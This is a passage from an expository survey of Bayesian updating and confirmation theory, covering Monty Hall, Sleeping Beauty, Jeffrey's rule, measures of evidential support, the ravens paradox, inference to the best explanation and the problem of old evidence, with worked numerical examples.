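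These arguments support the act of updating, but they assume that her old credences should still guide her. Time-slice Bayesians such as Hedden deny this. They hold that a person's credences should depend only on her present evidence, and that any link with her earlier credences is a by-product. The disagreement often makes no practical difference. If the geologist's evidence supported a conditional credence of 0.6 before the drilling, and supports a credence of 0.6 now that she has seen the rock, she should adopt 0.6 on either view. The two views differ if she decides on seeing the rock that her 0.6 had been careless.

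Decision theorists add a practical reason to follow through on a plan to conditionalize. Someone who now prefers to buy a site if its rock is porous should still prefer to buy it after seeing that the rock is porous. According to McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, conditionalization is the only way of updating that keeps plans and later choices consistent in this way. The argument for actually conditionalizing when the evidence arrives is thus reasonable for someone who still trusts her prior, but weak for someone who has stopped trusting it.

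### Monty Hall

Even someone who accepts the rule can apply it to the wrong proposition. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and a goat is behind each of the others. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers to let her switch to door 2.

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3, revealing a goat. She should conditionalize on the fact that the host opened door 3, which is more specific than the fact that the car is not there. Suppose he always opens a door that has a goat and that she did not pick, choosing at random if there are two. The probability that he would open door 3 is 1/2 if the car is behind door 1, 1 if it is behind door 2 and 0 if it is behind door 3. Multiplying each by the prior of 1/3 gives 1/6, 1/3 and 0. Dividing these by their sum, 1/2, gives a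 credence of 1/3 for door 1 and 2/3 for door 2, so she should switch. If she conditionalized only on the car not being behind door 3, her credence would be 1/2 for each remaining door and she would have no reason to switch.

The answer depends on how the host behaves. If he had opened one of the other doors without knowing where the car was, and happened to reveal a goat, the probability of what she saw would be 1/2 whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, so her credence in each should be 1/2. Two contestants who see the same goat behind the same door can rightly reach different conclusions if they know different things about the host.

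A contestant who conditionalizes only on the car not being behind the opened door is open to a sure loss. Whichever door the host opens, her credence that the car is behind door 1 will rise from 1/3 to 1/2. Before the host opens a door, a bookmaker can pay her $20 for a ticket that pays $60 if the car is behind door 1. Afterwards the bookmaker can sell it back to her for $30, and she has lost $10. Gallow showed that, in general, conditionalizing is safe only if no two of the propositions a person might learn can both be true. "The host opens door 2" and "the host opens door 3" meet this condition, but "not behind door 2" and "not behind door 3" are both true if the car is behind door 1.

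### When a person cannot tell what she has learned

The arguments for conditionalization also assume that what the geologist learns is true. Pettigrew (2020) credits Michael Rescorla with pointing this out. Most people would reject the assumption, since anyone can become certain of something false. The geologist may misread a label, for instance. Rescorla constructed a betting argument that does not need this assumption, and Pettigrew constructed a dominance argument that does not need it either.

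A harder problem arises when a person may be unable to tell from her evidence what that evidence is. Suppose a lookout thinks it equally likely that a distant lamp will flash or stay dark tonight. If it flashes, she learns that it did. If it stays dark, she learns nothing, and cannot rule out that she has learned that it flashed. If she conditionalizes, her credence in a flash rises to 1 if the lamp flashes and stays at 1/2 if it doesn't. Her expected posterior is therefore 3/4, although her prior is 1/2.

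Miriam Schoenfield showed that in such cases the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to conditionalize on having received the evidence, not on the evidence itself. The lookout receives no evidence only if the lamp stays dark, so if she receives none, she should be certain that it stayed dark. Gallow doubts that she can follow this plan, because it requires her to react differently in two situations that she can't reliably tell apart. He proposes a narrower account of which plans are available and works out the best of those.

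Yoaav Isaacs and Jeffrey Sanford Russell start instead from how reliably people carry out their plans. Suppose that one time in five when the lamp stays dark, the lookout reacts as if she had seen a flash. A plan to be certain of a flash whenever she seems to see one has an expected Brier penalty of 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. She would do better to plan for a credence of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 5/6, which lowers the expected penalty to about 0.083. This amounts to conditionalizing on her reaction. Isaacs and Russell argue that in other cases the most accurate plan does not amount to conditionalizing on anything.

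These approaches all judge plans by their expected accuracy but disagree about which plans a person can carry out. Isaacs and Russell's approach seems the most useful in practice, since it requires an error rate that one can often estimate. It also makes conditionalizing on one's evidence less important as an ideal, because the lookout's best credence depends on both her reliability and what she saw.

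### Forgetting

Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so it cannot account for forgetting. Frank Arntzenius described a case in which the mere risk of losing a memory should lower such a credence. A traveller to Shangri-La will go by the mountains if a fair coin lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. If she goes by the sea, the guardians will replace her memory of the journey with a false one of the mountains when she arrives. The coin lands heads, so she goes by the mountains and is certain on the way that she is doing so. Her memory is intact on arrival, but she would have the same memory if she had gone by the sea, so her credence that she came by the mountains should fall to 1/2.

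Michael Titelbaum's generalized rule covers this case. It requires a person to keep the same ratio between her credences in two possibilities if both are compatible with all her certainties at the earlier and later times. When the traveller arrives, she is certain of the same things as before the coin toss, so her credence in the mountains returns to 1/2. The rule does not determine which certainties she should give up, and there is no agreed answer.

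The Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga brought into philosophy in 2000, combines memory loss with uncertainty about the date. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. Lewis argued that on waking she learns nothing relevant to the coin, so by conditionalization her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. Elga argued for 1/3. If she were told that it is Monday, she should consider heads and tails equally probable. If she were told that the coin landed tails, she should consider Monday and Tuesday equally probable. Elga concluded that she should give each of the three possible wakings a credence of 1/3.

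Christopher Hitchcock defended Elga's answer with a betting argument. Suppose Beauty keeps a credence of 1/2 and bets $15 on tails at even odds on Sunday, then $10 on heads at even odds each time she wakes. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice. She loses $5 either way. However, she makes the second $10 bet only if the coin lands tails, when it is sure to lose, so her loss may reflect how the bets are arranged rather than a mistaken credence.

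### Uncertain evidence and Jeffrey's rule

Experience often makes nothing certain. In Jeffrey's example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Before looking, she has credences of 0.3 that it is green, 0.3 that it is blue and 0.4 that it is violet. Afterward, her credences are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. She can't conditionalize on "it is green" because she isn't certain that it is, and she may have no words for exactly how it looked.

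Jeffrey proposed that she keep her credences conditional on each colour and change only their weights. If E₁ to Eₙ are the possibilities that the experience affects directly, the rule is

New Cr(H) = Cr(H | E₁) × new Cr(E₁) + … + Cr(H | Eₙ) × new Cr(Eₙ)

Suppose her credence that the cloth will sell tomorrow is 0.4 if it is green, 0.4 if it is blue and 0.8 if it is violet.

| | Green | Blue | Violet | Credence that it will sell |
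|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that it will sell, given the colour | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | |
| Credence in the colour before looking | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.56 |
| Credence in the colour after looking | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.28 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.42 |

If one colour gets a credence of 1, Jeffrey's rule becomes ordinary conditionalization. Brad Armendt and Skyrms extended the betting arguments to Jeffrey's rule, though again only for people who plan their updates in advance. The rule is reasonable when the experience affects her credence in a sale only by changing her credences about the colour. If the candlelight also showed her a stain, her credence in a sale given each colour should change too. Jeffrey did not claim that such conditional credences must always stay fixed.

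The accuracy arguments fit Jeffrey's rule less well. Leitgeb and Pettigrew asked which credences would minimise someone's expected Brier penalty, calculated with her old credences, if she must adopt the new colour credences. Their answer conflicts with Jeffrey's rule. For each colour, it changes her credence that the cloth is that colour and will sell by the same amount as her credence that it is that colour and won't sell, except that neither can fall below 0. For violet, these credences fall from 0.32 and 0.08 to 0.05 and 0. She would then be certain that the cloth will sell if it is violet, although seeing it by candlelight gave her no evidence about the demand for violet cloth. Levinstein took the conflict as a reason to reject the Brier score, and on this example he seems right. If the penalty is instead the negative logarithm of her credence in the complete possibility that turns out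 to be true, the same method gives Jeffrey's rule. However, Pettigrew has shown that no strictly proper score that adds up penalties for separate propositions gives this result.

### Does the order of two glimpses matter?

Suppose a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight leaves someone with a credence of 0.7 that it is green, and a glimpse by lamplight leaves her with 0.6. She ends at 0.6 if the candle comes first and at 0.7 if the lamp does. Critics saw this dependence on order as a defect, because under ordinary conditionalization the order in which she learns two propositions does not affect her final credence.

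Jeffrey's defenders reply that the numbers 0.7 and 0.6 already reflect both the glimpse and what she believed beforehand. If the glimpses had come in the opposite order, she would have had different beliefs before each, so the same experience would have left her with different numbers. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also means that the rule's inputs do not separate the effect of the experience from what she already believed.

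In 1978 Hartry Field tried to separate the effect of an experience from the person's prior credences. In his proposal, an experience supplies a factor for each possibility, much like a likelihood, and the person multiplies her credences by these factors and rescales them to sum to 1. In the candlelight example, credences in green, blue and violet move from 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, so the factors are about 2.33, 0.83 and 0.125. A shop assistant who began with credences of 0.1 in green, 0.1 in blue and 0.8 in violet would move to 0.56, 0.20 and 0.24 after the same glimpse. Because the factors can be multiplied in any order, the order of the glimpses doesn't affect the final credences.

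Field's proposal has trouble with repeated experiences. If every look by the same candle favours green over blue by 2.8 to 1, ten looks favour green by about 30,000 to 1, although the tenth look tells her little that the first did not. We could give later looks factors close to 1, because she already knows how the cloth looks in this light, but the factor would then depend on what she already believes as well as on the experience.

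Jonathan Weisberg's objection relies on the same dependence. Suppose a glance at a jelly bean raises someone's credence that it is red from 0.3 to 0.9. Her credence that the lighting is deceptive is 0.1, and before the glance she considers the lighting irrelevant to the bean's colour. If she later learns that the lighting is deceptive, her credence in red should fall. But Jeffrey's rule keeps her credence in deceptive lighting at 0.1 given red and 0.1 given not red. Her credence in red given deceptive lighting is therefore (0.9 × 0.1) / 0.1 = 0.9, so learning about the lighting would not change her credence in red. Field's version has the same flaw if it assigns factors only to "red" and "not red".

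She can avoid this by applying the rule to finer possibilities, such as "red in normal light" and "red in deceptive light", and letting the glance raise only the first. This works for any source of error she has thought of, but Jeffrey's rule doesn't determine which sources to include. On Konek's alternative, she can refer to the experience itself, as "that", after the glance. She then considers how probable that experience would have been for each combination of color and lighting, and updates accordingly. This is close to ordinary conditionalization and makes the same demands on the prior. She also has to judge those probabilities when she already knows what she saw.

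## Measuring how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis

A person's credence in a hypothesis after updating does not show how strongly the evidence supports it. If a test raises a doctor's credence that a patient has a rare disease from 0.001 to 0.02, the disease is still very improbable, but the test result strongly supports the diagnosis. Carnap used the word "confirmation" both for being probable and for becoming more probable, and separated the two senses only after criticism from Popper. Bayesians now mostly use the second sense, in which evidence E confirms, or supports, a hypothesis H for a person if Cr(H | E) is greater than Cr(H).

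Evidence can support a claim without supporting everything the claim entails, even though whatever a claim entails is at least as probable as the claim itself. Learning that a card is black doubles the credence that it is the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26, but leaves the credence that it is an ace at 1/13.

### Three measures that disagree

The most popular measures of support are:

- the difference, Cr(H | E) − Cr(H)
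- the log-ratio, which is the logarithm of Cr(H | E) / Cr(H)
- the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of Cr(E | H) / Cr(E | not-H)

All three measures are positive when E supports H, negative when E counts against H, and zero when E is irrelevant. The logarithms don't affect the rankings, so the table omits them. The likelihood ratio is the Bayes factor for H against not-H, so it equals the new odds of H divided by the old odds.

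| Change in credence | Difference | Ratio | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.40 | 5 | 9 |
| From 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 11 |

A rise in probability from 0.90 to 0.99 is smaller than a rise from 0.10 to 0.50 when measured by difference or by ratio. It is larger when measured by likelihood ratio, because the odds increase by a factor of 11 (from 9 to 99) rather than 9 (from 1/9 to 1).

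For one person and one hypothesis, the three measures always agree about which of two findings gives more support, because each increases with the posterior. They can disagree only when the hypotheses or the priors differ. A fourth measure, Cr(H | E) − Cr(H | not-E), can rank the findings differently even for one person and one hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 0.5. A finding with probability 0.1 that would raise the hypothesis's probability to 0.8 scores 0.33 on this measure, while a finding with probability 0.5 that would raise it to only 0.7 scores 0.40.

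The difference measure is closest to the ordinary idea of support, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as how much a credence ought to rise. Its drawback is that equally good evidence can count for less and less. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.10 and gets three independent test results, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, moves to 0.50, then 0.90, then 0.988. By the difference measure, the third result gives less than a quarter as much support as the first, although it is just as informative.

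The ratio Cr(H | E) / Cr(H) has the advantage that, when two hypotheses compete to account for the same evidence, it favours whichever made the evidence more probable, whatever their priors. This is because it equals Cr(E | H) / Cr(E) by Bayes's theorem. *Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* considers judging measures by the traditional idea that inductive logic extends deductive logic, on which evidence that entails a hypothesis should give it the strongest possible support. The ratio fails this test. Proving a hypothesis with a prior of 0.9 multiplies its credence by only 1.11, so the ratio ranks the proof below evidence that raises another hypothesis from 0.10 to 0.50. The difference measure also ranks the proof lower (0.10 against 0.40). The likelihood ratio passes, since evidence that entails a hypothesis has probability 0 if the hypothesis is false, which makes the likelihood ratio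 infinite.

Fitelson and Hawthorne, in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*, consider the likelihood ratio the most suitable measure. It gives each of the three test results the same weight. However, the ratio depends on the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false, which is usually an average over many rival hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Two people who agree about what each rival predicts may still disagree about this average if their priors differ.

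Joyce argues that several measures are legitimate because they answer different questions. The difference between the posterior and the prior shows how far a person's opinion has moved, which matters if she is about to act on it. The likelihood ratio shows how well the evidence separates the hypothesis from its negation, so it is the most useful number to report to readers who start from different priors. Joyce's view seems right, but it means that anyone arguing about degrees of support has to specify the measure.

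### Ravens and white shoes

In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel discussed a puzzle about which observations support a generalization. A black raven seems to support "all ravens are black", because it is an instance of it. Whatever supports a claim also seems to support any logically equivalent claim. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", and a white shoe is an instance of that. So a white shoe seems to support "all ravens are black", which would mean that one could gather evidence about ravens without observing any.

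Hempel accepted this conclusion. Others have attacked the premise that instances always give support. The statistician I. J. Good imagined someone who knows that there are a million birds other than ravens, and either 100 ravens, all black, or 1,000 black ravens and one white one. A randomly chosen bird is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second case, so seeing one is evidence that not all ravens are black. Hempel objected that this example relied on background knowledge, which he had meant to exclude. In 2004 Patrick Maher used priors like Carnap's to find a counterexample without such knowledge.

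Most Bayesians who discuss the raven paradox accept that observing a white shoe supports the hypothesis that all ravens are black, but only negligibly. Suppose we draw an object at random from the universe, and non-black things outnumber ravens by a billion to one. Suppose also that if not all ravens are black, 10 percent of them are some other colour. Assume that the probability of drawing a raven and the probability of drawing a non-black thing are each the same whether or not all ravens are black.

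A black raven then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If some ravens are not black, one non-black thing in ten billion is a raven, and if all ravens are black, none is. A white shoe therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.0000000001. If someone's credence starts at 0.5, the raven raises it by about 0.026 and the shoe by about 25 trillionths.

Vranas objected in 2004 that nobody had given a good reason to assume that the probability of drawing a non-black thing is the same whether or not all ravens are black. The assumption matters because, if the colour of ravens makes no difference to everything else in the universe, a white shoe is equally probable in both cases and gives the hypothesis no support. Fitelson and Hawthorne assume only that non-black things outnumber ravens by about the same huge factor in both cases. A black raven then always supports the hypothesis more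 than a white shoe does, whether the shoe supports it a little, is neutral, or counts slightly against it. If 5 percent of ravens would be non-black if the hypothesis were false, then 100 black ravens have a likelihood ratio 169 times that of 100 white shoes.

Karmon (2026) argues that this comparison is the wrong one, because people see far more non-black things than ravens. In the example above, a person drawing at random would see about a billion non-black non-ravens for every black raven. Together, those billion objects have a likelihood ratio of about 1.105, almost as high as the raven's 1.11. Someone who had never seen a raven could then have nearly as much evidence about ravens' colour as someone who had. *The Raven and the Bayesian* had earlier objected that a great many non-black non-ravens would give substantial support. Karmon concludes that a white shoe must give no support, and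 that prior probabilities alone cannot explain why.

The combined figure is less strange than it looks if the draws are random, because on the rival view a billion random non-black things had an almost 10 percent chance of including a raven. Finding none is therefore modest evidence that there are no non-black ravens. But most people do not come across objects at random. Someone who opens a shoe cupboard already knows that she will not find a raven in it, so nothing she sees there could have counted against the hypothesis. Maher showed in 1999 that on certain priors of Carnap's kind, learning the colour of something already known not to be a raven leaves the credence that all ravens are black unchanged. The Bayesian answer therefore depends on how a person came across the shoe, which Hempel's puzzle does not specify.

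### Tacking on an irrelevant claim

Einstein's theory entails that the Sun deflects starlight. So does the longer claim that Einstein's theory is true and there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa. Observing the deflection therefore supports the longer claim too, although the observation has nothing to do with Europa.

Suppose the theory has a prior of 0.2, life on Europa has an independent credence of 0.5, and the deflection has a credence of 0.25. Observing the deflection then multiplies by 4 the credence in both the theory and the longer claim that adds life on Europa to it.

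| | Difference | Ratio | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theory alone (0.2 to 0.8) | 0.6 | 4 | 16 |
| The theory and life on Europa (0.1 to 0.4) | 0.3 | 4 | 6 |

Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) look for a solution in this kind of comparison. On the difference and likelihood-ratio measures, the evidence supports the theory more strongly than it supports the theory combined with the irrelevant claim that there is life on Europa. On the ratio measure, it supports both equally, which counts against the ratio as a measure of support. The combined claim still gains some support, but only because it contains the theory, and the credence in life on Europa stays at 0.5.

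Crupi and Tentori describe a more troublesome version of the problem, which arises when the evidence is unfavourable. If a finding lowers the probability of a theory from 0.5 to 0.2, it lowers the probability that the theory is true and there is life on Europa from 0.25 to 0.1. The finding then counts less against the combined claim than against the theory alone, both by the difference measure (a fall of 0.15 against 0.3) and by the likelihood ratio (1/3 against 1/4). A scientist could apparently soften a failed prediction by adding something irrelevant to her theory. Crupi and Tentori suggest that the choice of measure can solve this, for example by using one that divides each rise in probability by the largest rise possible and each fall by the largest fall possible. On this measure, both claims score −0.6 after the unfavourable finding, while after the favourable starlight evidence the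 theory scores 0.75 and the combined claim 0.33.

### Inference to the best explanation

People often argue that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, or abduction. Applied to credences, it requires a person to be more confident in better explanations of her evidence than in worse ones. Bayes's theorem has no term for explanation, so it is unclear whether this requirement is an extra rule.

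Van Fraassen argued in 1989 that explanatory quality cannot give a hypothesis support beyond what Bayes' theorem assigns it. Suppose an urn holds three balls, and it is equally likely to hold two violet and one green or two green and one violet. Drawing a violet ball should raise the credence that the urn is mostly violet from 1/2 to 2/3. Before rescaling, the mostly violet hypothesis has a weight of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the mostly green hypothesis has a weight of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Someone who favors good explanations might add a bonus of 1/6 to the better one, the mostly violet hypothesis. Her credence in it would then be (1/3 + 1/6)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4.

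This violates conditionalization, so a bookmaker who knows her plan can make a Dutch book against her over time, as with the geologist who planned to move to 0.5. With a $120 bet on the urn being mostly violet, she is sure to lose (3/4 − 2/3) × 1/2 × $120 = $5.

Many Bayesians reply that a hypothesis needs no bonus for explaining the evidence well, because explanatory quality already affects priors and likelihoods. Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, recalls that he and a friend once saw a second shadow leave a bathroom they had thought empty. Pettigrew concluded that they had failed to notice his friend's mother going in, while his friend concluded that it was a ghost. The friend may have had a higher prior for ghosts, or have thought that a ghost would be quite likely to appear in this way. Samir Okasha, Peter Lipton and Leah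 Henderson have defended versions of this reply. Lipton argues that people who cannot calculate probabilities use their sense of a good explanation to estimate them. Henderson argues that a preference for good explanations emerges from probabilities that a Bayesian has independent reasons to adopt.

This reply shows that Bayesians can prefer better explanations, but not that they must. Jonathan Weisberg proposed in 2009 limiting the permitted priors so that whenever one hypothesis explains the evidence better than another, it also has the higher credence given that evidence. Inference to the best explanation would then partly answer the problem of the priors. The proposal would also require an independent standard for judging explanations, since otherwise the friend who believes in ghosts could say that his priors meet the requirement.

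Igor Douven defends the bonus. In 1999 he pointed out that a person can avoid the Dutch book by choosing a different prior, one that conditionalization updates to the same posteriors as the bonus rule. Pettigrew replies that such a prior violates the Principal Principle. In the urn example, the person would need a credence of 3/4 in drawing violet from an urn they know to be two-thirds violet.

Douven also argued that the risk of a Dutch book may be worth taking if the bonus rule does better in other ways, and he tested this with computer simulations. An urn holds ten balls, each violet or green, and all eleven possible compositions start with equal credence. For each composition, he simulated 1,000 series of 500 draws with replacement. One set of credences followed conditionalization, and the other gave a bonus to the hypothesis that best explained all the draws so far. For every composition,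 the most likely moment for the credence in the true composition to first pass 0.9 came earlier with the bonus rule, and so did the moment after which it stayed above 0.9. He suggested that a researcher testing a medical treatment would want to become confident in the true hypothesis sooner.

Pettigrew objects that this measure of speed gives high scores to terrible rules. Someone could ignore the first nine draws and then, after the tenth, become certain that the urn has exactly as many violet balls as she has seen. If she is ever right, she is right at the tenth draw, so by Douven's measure she beats both rules. Pettigrew adds that a researcher deciding when to release a treatment should weigh the benefits of being early against the harms of being wrong. If she chooses by expected utility, she should expect conditionalization to lead to the best decisions.

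A further simulation measured accuracy by the Brier score after 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 draws. At every point and for every composition, the bonus rule was more likely than conditionalization to produce the more accurate credences. But its wins were small and its losses large, so conditionalization still had the better expected accuracy. Douven thinks it reasonable to care about being more accurate most of the time. Pettigrew compares this to giving a drug because it helps in two cases out of three, when it is equally likely to help very slightly, help slightly or do terrible harm. The comparison is persuasive, because someone who makes large errors has little reason to be reassured that they are rare.

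Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers (2017) then simulated groups. Each member drew balls from her own urn, and all the urns had the same composition. She updated on her draws, then averaged her credences with those of members whose opinions were close enough to hers. For most compositions, some version of the bonus rule left the group more accurate on average than conditionalization did. But the members who conditionalized on their draws still averaged one another's opinions instead of conditionalizing on them. When people have separate evidence, averaging tends to produce credences that are too cautious, as with the two geologists, and a bonus that makes everyone bolder may partly correct for this. The result is useful for groups that average their opinions, but it is weak evidence against conditionalization.

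According to the BJPS Review of Books, Douven's book *The Art of Abduction* treats avoiding Dutch books and minimizing inaccuracy as only some of the possible virtues of an updating rule. The simulations support the modest claim that a rule can serve one goal better at the expense of others. *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* seeks a middle way and suggests replacing the Lockean thesis with the Humean thesis, Leitgeb's view that belief requires a stably high credence. Explanatory reasoning could then help determine what a person should believe outright, while conditionalization would still govern her credences.

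## Old evidence and hypotheses nobody had thought of

If evidence supports a hypothesis by raising a person's credence in it, evidence the person already has seems unable to support anything. Yet scientists often argue from such evidence. Astronomers had known since the mid-nineteenth century that Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, moves forward slightly faster than Newtonian theory allows. Late in 1915, Einstein derived an excess of 43 arcseconds per century from general relativity, which agreed with the observed 45, give or take 5. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style*, notes that physicists then and now have regarded this as the most powerful of the theory's early tests.

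Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, pointed out that Bayes's theorem gives the old observations no force. Someone who is certain of the evidence E has Cr(E) = 1, and therefore also Cr(E | H) = 1, so

Cr(H | E) = 1 × Cr(H) / 1 = Cr(H)

The problem of old evidence remains almost as serious if a physicist is slightly less than certain of the evidence. If her credence in Mercury's excess perihelion advance is 0.999, conditionalizing on it would raise a credence of 0.2 in general relativity only to 0.2002.

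In 1992 John Earman used the same case to raise a different problem, about updating. Einstein rightly became more confident of his theory by calculating, without collecting any data, but conditionalization as Bayesians usually understand it forbids any change of credence without new evidence. Glymour's problem is about what "E supports H" means, and it persists today because Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence for relativity even though it no longer makes any physicist more confident of the theory.

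### Imagining away the evidence

One reply to Glymour is to ask how much the evidence would raise a person's credence if she did not already have it. For example, when a coin has landed heads twice in three tosses, people who want to know whether it is fair use the probability that this result had before the tosses. Howson defended this kind of reply in *The 'old evidence' problem* (1991).

Glymour had objected that there is no such moment in Mercury's case. Urbain Le Verrier first calculated the excess, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890. Both used an approximation that left open the possibility that the whole excess was a mathematical error, until Eric Doolittle confirmed the excess by another method in 1912. Confidence in the excess grew over decades, so there is no single earlier credence to use. Ellery Eells added in 1990 that some theories would never have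 been formulated without the evidence, and that a person may even owe her life to knowing it, in which case she would have had no credences without it.

Howson later gave up this approach for an objective Bayesian one. On his 2017 view, the probabilities in Bayes's theorem express how strongly one body of information supports a claim, whatever anyone believes. Given relativity and the rest of the physics of 1915, Mercury's excess precession has a probability of 1. Given Newtonian theory and the same physics, its probability is tiny, because the observed excess is nine times its margin of error. The Bayes factor is so large that any non-negligible prior for relativity leads to a high posterior.

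This explains why Mercury's orbit supports relativity now as much as it did in 1915, but it requires an objective notion of probability that subjective Bayesians reject. It does less to solve Earman's problem, because the facts about Mercury were the same before and after Einstein's calculation and so cannot by themselves explain why his credence rose.

### Discovering that the theory fits

Einstein did learn in 1915 that his theory entails the excess. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, proposed that this discovery raised Einstein's credence in the theory. But a perfectly coherent person is certain of every logical truth, so she would see at once everything that a new theory entails, and her first credence in it would already reflect this.

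Garber's solution was to treat "H entails E" as a sentence without internal structure, like "it is raining". Coherence then permits any credence in it, and Garber added only that a person who is certain of both H and "H entails E" must be certain of E. He proved that, for some credences that meet this requirement, discovering the entailment raises the credence in H even though E is already certain. For others, the discovery lowers it, so his followers have looked for further conditions that a reasonable scientist would meet.

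Jeffrey proposed that learning that a theory makes a definite prediction about the evidence, without learning which, should not lower our credence in the theory. Suppose a physicist in 1915 has a credence of 0.2 in relativity, 0.3 that it entails the excess, 0.3 that it entails that there is none, and 0.4 that it entails neither. Jeffrey's proposal requires her credence in relativity, given that it makes one of the two predictions, to be at least 0.2. If relativity entails that there is no excess, it is false, because the excess is real. Since she thinks the two predictions equally likely, her credence in relativity given that it entails the excess must be at least 0.4. Discovering that it does would then at least double her credence in it. Jan Sprenger objected in 2015 that definite predictions make a theory more worth testing but no more likely to be true. Popper even thought that theories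 that say more about the world are less probable.

Hartmann and Fitelson (2015) replaced entailment with explanation and brought in the theory's best rival. Their conditions compare the theory's probability when it alone explains the evidence, when only the rival does, when both do and when neither does. For example, the theory must be more probable if it alone explains the evidence than if neither does. Eva and Hartmann (2020), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, found that these conditions still allow a strange result. The theory can become less probable when we learn that it explains the evidence and its rival doesn't.

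Eva and Hartmann avoid this by considering a single proposition, that the theory is the only available explanation of the evidence. They assume only that the theory is more probable if this proposition is true than if it is false. Suppose a physicist's credence in relativity is 0.6 if it is the only available explanation of Mercury's orbit and 0.1 if it is not. If Einstein's calculation raises her credence that it is the only available explanation from 0.2 to 0.9, Jeffrey's rule raises her credence in relativity from 0.20 to 0.55. Other explanations existed, such as an unseen planet called Vulcan and a ring of matter around the Sun, but by 1915 they were not serious competitors.

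Sprenger combined the two approaches. He asked how much the discovery would affect a scientist who understands the theories well but reasons imperfectly and does not fully know the observations. Eva and Hartmann replied that competent scientists with the same understanding can have different credences, as cosmologists do about dark matter, so Sprenger's description does not determine whose credences to use.

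All the proposals that rely on discovering an entailment clash with logical omniscience. A person who follows Garber's proposal must be certain of "if U, then V" when it is a simple tautology, yet she may doubt that H entails E even when H and E have the same logical form as U and V. Howson calls this selective blindness, since her credences are coherent only if the meanings of the sentences are ignored. He also objects that Einstein and his colleagues took Mercury's motion itself to confirm the theory, not a fact of logic. On his account, the calculation may have raised Einstein's confidence without supporting the theory.

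It seems right to separate the cause of a change in credence from the evidence that justifies it, and this suggests that the two problems need different answers. Glymour's problem needs an account of how the facts bear on the theory, which Howson gives. Earman's problem needs an account of what changed in Einstein's mind, and the obvious candidate is the discovery of a logical connection. Bayesians still lack a satisfactory theory of rational credence for people who have not worked out all the consequences of what they believe.

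Garber notes that if someone builds a theory specifically to account for a set of data, its fit with those data should not raise her credence in it, because she knew about the fit from the start. A theory rigged to match Mercury's orbit would entail the excess precession just as relativity does. Demski's *Problem of Old Evidence* reports Marcus Hutter's answer, which is to give higher priors to theories with shorter descriptions. Relativity is so concise that Einstein could not have built information about Mercury into it, whereas a rigged theory would need a longer description.

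### The catch-all hypothesis

Earman also described a student who hears in her first lesson on relativity that it accounts for Mercury's orbit. She never had a credence below 1 in the facts about the orbit, so she cannot have conditionalized on them. Yet she rightly becomes less confident of Newtonian theory. Conditionalization can only redistribute credence among hypotheses that a person has already considered, and she had not considered relativity.

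One way to make room for new theories is to reserve some credence for the catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. But it is hard to assign this hypothesis a likelihood, because a physicist can't work out how Mercury should move just from the claim that some unlisted theory is true. Howson's calculation avoids the difficulty by treating Newtonian theory as the only alternative to relativity. Suppose that, leaving Mercury aside, relativity has a prior of 0.2, Newtonian theory 0.7 and the catch-all 0.1. If the excess is practically certain on relativity and practically impossible on Newtonian theory, the posterior of relativity is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1x), where x is the probability of the excess given the catch-all. This is about 0.98 if x is 0.05, but only 0.67 if x is 1.

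Glymour showed that if a person has some credence in the catch-all hypothesis but omits it when calculating the probability of the evidence, her credences become incoherent. She can still compare the listed hypotheses with one another, because the probability of the evidence cancels in the ratio of their posteriors.

Suppose an engineer is investigating why a footbridge collapsed. Her credence is 0.60 that the cause was corrosion, 0.30 that it was overloading and 0.10 that it was something else. She then finds a pattern of cracks that has a probability of 0.05 if the cause was corrosion and 0.10 if it was overloading. The prior times the likelihood is 0.03 for both causes, so she should now think them equally probable. But how probable they are depends on the probability of the cracks given some other cause, which she has no way to calculate. If it is 0.05, her credence in each named cause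 should be 0.46. If it is 0.5, her credence in each should be 0.27.

A colleague then suggests a faulty batch of steel, which would produce such cracks half the time. The engineer decides that this hypothesis would have deserved 0.04 of her reserved 0.10 before she saw the cracks. She still guesses that the cracks would have a probability of 0.05 under the hypotheses covered by the remaining 0.06.

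| Cause | Credence before the cracks | Probability of the cracks | Product | Credence after the cracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.36 |
| Overloading | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.36 |
| Faulty steel | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.24 |
| Something else | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.04 |

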